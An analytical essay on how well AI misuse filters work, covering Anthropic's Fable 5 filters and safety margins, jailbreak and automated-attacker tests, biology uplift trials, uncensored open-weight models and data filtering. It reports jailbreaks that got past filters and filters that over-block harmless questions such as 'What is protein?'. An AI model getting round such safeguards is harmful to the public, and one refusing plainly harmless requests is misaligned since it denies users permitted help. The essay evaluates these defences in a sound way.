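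Some innocent users trigger the filters by mistake more than others, because false positives cluster around the forbidden subject. The improved 2025 filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. A filter with an average false positive rate of 0.05% can therefore go unnoticed by most people and still be a constant nuisance to a chemist. Larger filters made fewer of these mistakes, so Anthropic expects the problem to shrink as models improve.

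### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of the same underlying model, as are their 5.2 successors. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strict filters, and Mythos 5, with some of those filters lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure.

Anthropic gave Fable filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. It also restricted help with building frontier AI models. The cybersecurity filter follows the 2026 design, with a probe that checks everything and a separate filter that helps judge whatever the probe flags. According to the Anthropic system card, the training examples lean towards long tasks that the model does by itself, because those would enable the most widespread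 abuse.

When the filters flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who connect to Fable directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose the fallback. In early figures, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, and in those sessions Fable was effectively the same as Mythos.

Whether the fallback prevents harm depends on what Opus 4.8 can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's own tests, run with the safeguards off, only partly support this. Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The gap was much smaller when the models had to reproduce known flaws from a description,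 where Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. The fallback therefore hinders someone building a new attack much more than someone reproducing a known flaw.

The filters can also take many turns to flag a long task. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in attacking the software that runs web pages in Chrome, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. Anthropic concludes from its tests that Fable offers no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. This seems broadly right for long attacks, though an attacker still gets some use of the stronger model before the filters flag the attempt.

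### A deliberately wide safety margin

Some of Fable's false positives are intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes requests as running from clearly harmless to clearly dangerous, with ambiguous ones in between, such as looking for security flaws in a program. Anthropic blocks the dangerous and ambiguous requests, along with a band of probably harmless ones that it calls the safety margin. It made this band much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

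If letting a harmful request through is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, then blocking is the better choice whenever 1,000 × p is greater than 1 − p, where p is the probability that the request is harmful. This is true for any p above about one in 1,000, so it can make sense to block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The fallback lowers the threshold further. If getting an answer from Opus is only a tenth as bad for an innocent user as getting no answer, it makes sense to divert anything with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. This assumes that Opus can't do the harm itself, which is more plausible for difficult attacks than for simple ones.

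The margin also provides some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets past a filter with a wide margin can still obtain nothing dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which mostly unlock requests inside the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior, and from universal ones. It classified the bypass that led to both models' suspension in June as minor.

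Tests before the launch suggest that Fable was much harder to misuse than its predecessors. Anthropic built an automated attacker and gave it up to 400 turns to get a model to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak within a few hours that got Fable to answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, it could sometimes get Fable through several steps of an attack. It could not reliably complete long attacks, but was still trying when Fable launched.

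Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, on the grounds that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a result, the filter sometimes caught plainly harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the fallback the day after the launch.

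A developer can reduce such false positives by narrowing the margin and accepting more risk, or by training a filter that better distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes mainly the second approach. In August the company rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. After the change, people could ask Fable about their symptoms or lab results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

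Anthropic widened the safety margin for cybersecurity again with Fable 5.1 in September because the new model was better at hacking. The company also began to let all users search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5's filters had blocked as too ambiguous.

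## How much harm a blocked answer can prevent

Anthropic's tests measure how hard it is to get past a filter, but not how much harm the filter prevents. That also depends on how many people are trying to hurt others, how many of them would use the model, and how much it would help them. Most of these numbers are guesses, but in biology, researchers have measured the last one, called uplift, directly. One study gave 153 beginners access to a laboratory for eight weeks.

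### Five numbers multiplied together

The harm that a restriction prevents in a year is roughly:

N · m · h · u · D

N is the number of serious attempts to cause harm in a year, and m is the share of those attempts in which the person would rely on this model if it had no restrictions. h is the chance that the block holds and the person finds no equally good substitute. The uplift, u, is the chance of success with the unrestricted model minus the chance with other available means, and D is the damage from one successful attempt.

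Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten people a year try to make a biological weapon. Five of them would rely on the model for help, and the filter permanently blocks three of those five from getting it. Each has a 5% chance of success with the model and a 3% chance without it, an uplift of 2 percentage points. A successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The filter then prevents an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 600 deaths a year. In most years it would make no difference, but about once every 17 years it would prevent an attack.

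Halving any of the five numbers halves the result, but some of the numbers are much more uncertain than others. The table below changes one invented number at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

| Invented example | Low | Middle | High | Deaths prevented per year, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (N) | 3 | 10 | 30 | 180 to 1,800 |
| Share relying on this model (m) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 300 to 1,200 |
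| Block holds, no equal substitute (h) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 300 to 1,000 |
| Uplift (u) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 to 3,000 |
| Deaths per success (D) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 60 to 6,000 |

Most of the uncertainty here comes from the damage per success, which a filter can't change. Uplift is the next largest source, and its range includes zero. If uplift is zero, the filter prevents nothing, regardless of how good it is or how destructive the weapon is. Improving the filter matters less than one might expect, since even a perfect filter, in a world with no substitutes, would prevent 1,000 deaths a year in this example instead of 600.

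Because h is a probability, it can't be more than 1. The harm prevented therefore can't be more than N · m · u · D, the harm the model would add if it had no restrictions.

### Filters that cost an attacker time

The formula treats a block as something that either holds or fails. In practice, a determined person can often get past it eventually, and what matters is whether they are willing to spend the time. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this into a more formal version of the calculation. They consider attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and write the yearly risk as:

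R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is again the damage per success. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. A developer would calculate R for a world without the model, one with an unrestricted model and one with a restricted model, changing only p(t).

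Restrictions change it by adding a delay:

p_restricted(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

Someone who sends Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r answers from an unrestricted model. If the model is restricted, they need another E(r) days to find ways around the restrictions before they have the same chance of success. The developer estimates E(r) by paying red-teamers to get past the restrictions and measuring how long they take.

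Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers to have any chance of success and asks three questions a day. Getting the answers takes 30 days without restrictions, or 90 days if getting past the filter adds 60. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 90, the filter prevents 80% of the successes, even though everyone who persists gets past it.

A filter that people can bypass may still prevent most of the harm by slowing them down. But that delay can disappear overnight if someone posts a universal jailbreak online. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example numbers. The risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because the attacks they modeled take a long time to carry out. That would give the developer time to repair the filter or withdraw the model. They acknowledge that the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests,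 and that their simulation is highly simplified, with very uncertain inputs.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

How much would a given uplift in the laboratory matter to the rest of the world? Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates this for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or a very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. The estimate multiplies six numbers:

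- people with the necessary education and money
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who could also overcome the practical obstacles outside it, such as avoiding the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the deaths that would follow

Righetti then imagines future AI that enables an extra 10 percentage points of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps them to draw up workable plans. These are the central estimates, assuming nobody takes further precautions:

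| Righetti's estimates | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| 90% range for those deaths | 146 to 35,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 |

The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti expects the newly capable people to be less likely to attack anyone. In the AI scenario, about 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would attempt an attack each year, compared with 0.06 in every million graduates. Even the rate for graduates is twice what Righetti assumes without the AI. A model could therefore add harm by leading more people to attempt an attack, as well as by helping them succeed, and a trial that measures only success rates would miss the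 extra attempts.

If these estimates are right, perfect restrictions on all such AI would prevent about 12,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose less, from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. The ranges are so wide that the totals are not very reliable. The more useful result is that an uplift of only 10 percentage points, together with help in planning, could matter a great deal if the attack could cause an epidemic.

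### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Righetti had to assume the uplift, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure it. Righetti was one of the study's senior researchers. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before a statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

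From late June to late August 2025, both groups worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and materials themselves. Three of their five tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate by itself. Together, these "core" tasks stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

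The models ran without content filters, although their refusal training may still have had some effect.

In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily produce a difference this small (P = 0.759). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

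| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps Hong and colleagues tracked.

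Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI probably helped a little and is unlikely to have helped a lot. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

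The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a single project, as a real attacker would.

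Even so, the result surprised most forecasters. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual result, with medians of 30% and 40%.

### The most that filters could have prevented

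Anthropic had released one of the models in the trial, Claude Opus 4, the month before, with new weapons filters as a precaution. The trial gave beginners this model and its rivals without the filters, and the beginners completed the core tasks no more often than people with a search engine. If that reflects the true uplift, the filters were preventing almost no harm from beginners of this kind, and it hardly mattered how easy the filters were to bypass.

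In the combined analysis of the three core tasks, AI made success an estimated 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, this gives an uplift of roughly 2 percentage points, with anything from −2 to +9 plausible. If the other four numbers in the invented example stay the same, the filter would prevent about 630 deaths a year at the central estimate and 2,670 at the top of the range. At the bottom, it would cause 600 deaths a year, because it would block bad advice that would have made attackers less likely to succeed.

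The top of that range is close to the 10 points in Righetti's scenario, although influenza is harder to make than the virus in the trial. The trial therefore makes a large uplift from mid-2025 models unlikely, but does not rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

A large uplift in the laboratory might also raise the overall risk by less than expected. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. Under that assumption, their median estimate for the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This may be partly because the definition of such an outbreak included accidents, such as a leak from a professional laboratory, which a chatbot's filter would do little to prevent.

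None of this makes Anthropic's precaution unreasonable. In the summer of 2025, the median forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an argument that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them. Filters take months to build, and using them early gives developers time to reduce false positives. On this view, developers who filter a fairly harmless model are practicing for a dangerous one. I put more weight on this argument than on any harm the filters prevented in 2025, but it holds only if later models add more danger.

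The trial also measured uplift only for beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained biologists can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they may gain more from the same answers. Testing this would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at novel research is hard to define.

### Much larger gains on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one longer programming task each, either with AI or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

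Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, so it somewhat overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase. That is a big improvement, but novices with AI still got about five in six answers wrong.

On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were probably not using the models as well as they could have.

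The study's most alarming figure is the summary's claim that 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite safeguards. In the full text, the claim is only that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty. The researchers used language models to look for such signs in participants' writing, so someone who never mentioned safeguards would count towards the 89.6%. Many of the questions may also have been ones that a sensible restriction should allow. Only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, so the figure is poor evidence about Anthropic's newer filters.

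The sample is also small, with ten people supplying the answers for most of the tests. Some participants had experience writing prompts or evaluating models, and a few found test questions online. These problems make the exact size of the effect doubtful, but they probably don't explain all of it.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may deter attackers better than refusals do, since people who are refused know to look elsewhere. This would be an exception to the limit on what a restriction can prevent, because wrong answers could spoil attempts that would have succeeded without any AI. But the model would also mislead every student wrongly identified as an attacker, who would at least have recognised a refusal.

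### How both results can be true

AI adds little when people already have the information they need, and the two studies differed in how easily people could find that information without AI. Zhang and colleagues chose questions that are hard to answer with a search engine. In the laboratory study, people had eight weeks to learn standard techniques that others have explained many times, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for one long virology task, novices with AI scored 53.4% and those without it scored 58.2%.

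An early mistake also matters more in laboratory work than on a test, because it can ruin everything that follows. Suppose that a project needs three correct decisions in a row, and AI raises the chance of making each one from 5% to 17%. The chance of getting all three right rises about fortyfold, from roughly 0.01% to 0.5%. But if 77 people tried it with AI and 77 without, the most likely outcome is that nobody in either group would succeed.

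*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from doing experiments and is hard to pick up from text, explained only part of the laboratory result. Many people had given it as the explanation. The paper looked at the DNA task, in which people had to choose the right pieces before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so clumsy laboratory work seemed to be the main obstacle.

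But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did. The models had often given bad advice about a step that needed no manual skill.

If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been about 32% instead of 16%, compared with 18% for the internet group. This estimate is high, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful in the laboratory too. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have produced a noticeable uplift.

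Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. This has some support, since 55% of internet-only beginners managed to grow human cells. The implication for filters is less clear. If beginners learn practical skills easily, missing information may be what stops them, and a model could supply it. But if they can also find that information on YouTube, the model adds little.

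### Models from late 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back in the trial. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better, which matters because beginners write many of them. Both changes should raise uplift and therefore increase the amount of harm a filter could prevent.

After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only a small change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% if it did so in 2030. Their first predictions were much too high, and these may be too low, especially as they made them before anyone had analysed the models' mistakes.

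AI still seems to help less with experiments than with other research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Choosing the next step is harder than following an established method, so a low score on this test provides only limited reassurance about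 misuse.

Future attackers may not need to do all the laboratory work themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test that uses harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone. If models can eventually direct real equipment, a trial of how well beginners use a pipette will underestimate how much models help attackers.

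Neither of the 2026 studies compared people using a restricted model with people using the same model without restrictions. A trial could do this with three groups, the third using only the internet. The gap between the unrestricted and internet groups would show how much the model adds, and the gap between the unrestricted and restricted groups would show how much of that the restrictions remove. By a standard calculation, the trial would need about 430 people in each group, or nearly 1,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 5% and 10%. The 2025 trial, with 153 people, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running.

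## Where refused users can turn instead

Someone whom one chatbot refuses can try another. This is substitution, and it limits what any single restriction can achieve. If everyone a filter stops moves to an equally good model, the filter prevents nothing, however well it works. In practice some people give up and others settle for something worse. The harm calculation in the previous section ignored substitutes that are useful but not as good. Allowing for them, the share of a model's added harm that a working restriction still prevents is roughly:

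1 − s · v

Here s is the share of refused people who switch, and v is the uplift they get from the substitute as a fraction of what the restricted model would have given them. If 80% switch, the restriction prevents 60% of the harm when the substitute provides half the uplift, but only 28% when the substitute provides 90% of it.

Researchers have measured the quality of substitutes in some detail. Estimates of how many refused users switch to them are mostly guesswork, because a developer can't see what users do after they leave.

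### How good the alternatives are

The strongest evidence that switching is easy comes from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had been among the best closed models four months earlier. Safeguards barely interfered with AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw.

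Switching can also save money. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimates $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In June, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2's limits are to bypass, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

GLM-5.2 is much weaker than the models with the strictest filters. CAISI scored it at 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's software, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled.

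Running the full model privately also takes more than a laptop, and CAISI used data-centre chips. Models small enough for a home computer take up to a year to catch up with the frontier, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

How much a substitute matters therefore depends on the task. Any model can write a threatening message, so v is close to 1 and a restriction on one chatbot achieves little. Weaker models could match the output in the bypass report that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, so v was close to 1 there too. For an attack that only the newest models can carry out, v may be well below a half, and a restriction can prevent a lot of harm even if everyone switches to another model.

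### Counting uncensored models

A refused user can also look for a model whose refusals someone has already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is a census of these models from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, using 55 keywords that included Chinese and Japanese terms, and reviewed everything published by 15 prolific accounts. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates into categories and discard 30% as irrelevant. 10a Labs ran a similar search for applications on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643.

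| Category | Count | What 10a Labs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | Repositories (project pages) with a model whose safety behavior someone deliberately changed |
| Compressed redistributions | 8,164 | Repositories that repackage such a model to run on ordinary computers |
| Merged models | 547 | Repositories that blend models together |
| Malicious datasets | 178 | Repositories with data rather than a model |
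| Applications | 1,643 | GitHub projects that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model |
| Applications classed as malicious | 411 (25%) | Projects designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards |

No human checked GPT-5's sorting, so the error rate is unknown. The census counts repositories rather than distinct models, which inflates the totals if two accounts host the same model. It also misses private projects and other hosting sites, which lowers the totals.

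The redistributions make removal difficult. Each original has 2.4 of them on average, and three accounts produced 52% of the total. One of those accounts, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere.

The 25% figure needs some care because 10a Labs classed the other 75% of applications as ambiguous. Its results include no harmless category, even though 16% of the projects are tools for processing documents. A newspaper that uses an uncensored model to summarise war crimes testimony because an ordinary one keeps refusing would presumably count as ambiguous. Most of the projects also seem to be obscure. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these projects had about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each.

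The census is more useful as evidence of how the effort required affects the number of uncensored models and applications. In November 2025 a new tool made removing refusals much easier, and the output of original uncensored models rose from about 89 a month to 338. But the number of new applications had started rising months earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs links this growth to a registry that lets people install a model with a single command. About 43% of the applications mention that registry in their instructions, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

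If developers choose whatever is easiest to install, a little inconvenience probably deters some attackers too. The evidence is based only on timing, though, and growing interest in AI applications of every kind in 2025 could also explain it. The evidence also suggests that this protection is fragile, because one convenient service can remove the inconvenience for everyone. Companies already sell online access to uncensored models, in one case for 20 cents per million input tokens, and their customers don't need a powerful computer or any technical skill.

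### Downloads and harm

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked more closely at criminal use. They mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face derive from one another and from known datasets, then used a small set of labelled examples to infer which of the rest were uncensored, arriving at 11,598. They tested a random sample of 84 of these and found all of them uncensored, so the true share of uncensored models among the 11,598 is very probably above 96%.

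Their definition is broader than 10a Labs', however, because it covers any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. The most popular model on the list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model on which people build all sorts of products. Its more than 19 million downloads come mostly from those people, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for dangerous AI.

Download figures are a poor measure of harm, even for models that someone has deliberately altered. An automated system may download the same file hundreds of times, while a single download can supply a website that thousands of people use. Some of those people want to write horror stories or test their own company's security. The figures also do not show how many people turned to these models because another model had refused them.

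Lin and colleagues' evidence on applications is more direct. Of 188 AI applications they examined on the web, 52 ran on uncensored models, and they found another 229 on GitHub. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums, mostly about erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were giving beginners detailed instructions, so lack of skill may deter fewer people than one would expect. Thirty-two listings is not many, and a listing does not show that anyone committed a crime. But some of the erotic material involved children, and because a model needs no advanced abilities to produce that, restrictions on the best closed models offer very little protection against it.

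Open-weight models sometimes give harmful answers even when nobody has removed their refusals. In *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, tested 17 open-weight models as their developers had released them, running each of ten prompts ten times on every model. The models gave harmful answers 68% of the time to a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers, 44% of the time to one asking for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, and 14% of the time to one seeking Holocaust denial material.

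These rates probably overstate the danger, and ADL calls the work exploratory. ADL detected harmful answers partly by searching for words such as "weapon" and "bomb", which a responsible answer about guns might well contain, although its researchers also reviewed some answers themselves. Most of the addresses were wrong, and synagogues are easy to find on a map.

Closed models also did not always score as safer than open ones. On ADL's combined safety score, out of 100, OpenAI's closed GPT-4o got 94, Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 got 84, and OpenAI's newer closed model, GPT-5, got 75. ADL suggests that GPT-5 may have lost points because of its training in safe completions, which led to fewer refusals.

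### What a few months are worth

If open-weight models eventually match today's restricted ones, a restriction buys time. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model and finding out how long ago a closed model first did as well. Apart from the two government institutes, recent estimates come from Epoch AI, from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

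| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
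| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

A reasonable estimate is that open-weight models now lag the leading closed models by three to four months in general ability and four to seven in hacking. It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures show a clear fall from the 6 to 10 months it measured for hacking through most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate, which relies on different tests, is at the top of AISI's new range. AISI also warns that open-weight models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

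Software developers with early access to the restricted model can do a lot in that time. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview. That was about as many as it had fixed in the previous 14 months. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla partly credits its own improved methods for directing the models. Attackers can't use a later open-weight model to exploit the fixed bugs in an updated browser.

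Software updates are a weak point because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

The value of the delay therefore depends on how quickly defenders work. Suppose a browser maker fixes 15% of its remaining flaws each month. It will have fixed 48% of the flaws it started with after four months, and 68% after seven. A hospital that fixes only 3% a month will have fixed 11% after four months and 19% after seven. These numbers are invented, but the contrast is realistic. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release who points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

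Open-weight models also help defenders. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. In October, a wave of newly disclosed flaws overstretched security teams. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since people were at least trying to patch everything.

Developers of open-weight models can lengthen the interval themselves by delaying release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That delay was short compared with the existing lag. Even seven months would achieve less in biology than in software, because vaccines and disease monitoring usually take longer to develop than a browser update.

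### Safeguards that survive a download

The alternative to relying on the lag is to make open-weight models harder to misuse. The most promising method is to remove dangerous material before the main training, so that the model learns little of it that anyone could later unlock. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used this method to build the models, mentioned earlier, that resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, and trained another model on unfiltered text for comparison. Their filter first flagged documents containing several words associated with biological threats. In the more careful version, a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The strictest version removed all of them, about 8% of the total. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

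O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. When the models could not compare the possible answers, those trained on filtered text did no better than chance. They matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The retraining used about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, and earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps. One of the strongest older methods failed even after retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles, a practical problem because businesses often retrain models for innocent reasons.

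The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the experiment does not show what a well-funded attacker could do. The filtered models also answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage could read it themselves. That reply is convincing for single facts but less so for a long project, in which a model might combine hundreds of documents that a beginner could not follow.

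Partial filtering seems to achieve much less. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose data had not been cut this way. Filtering is likely to work better for biology than for hacking, which uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

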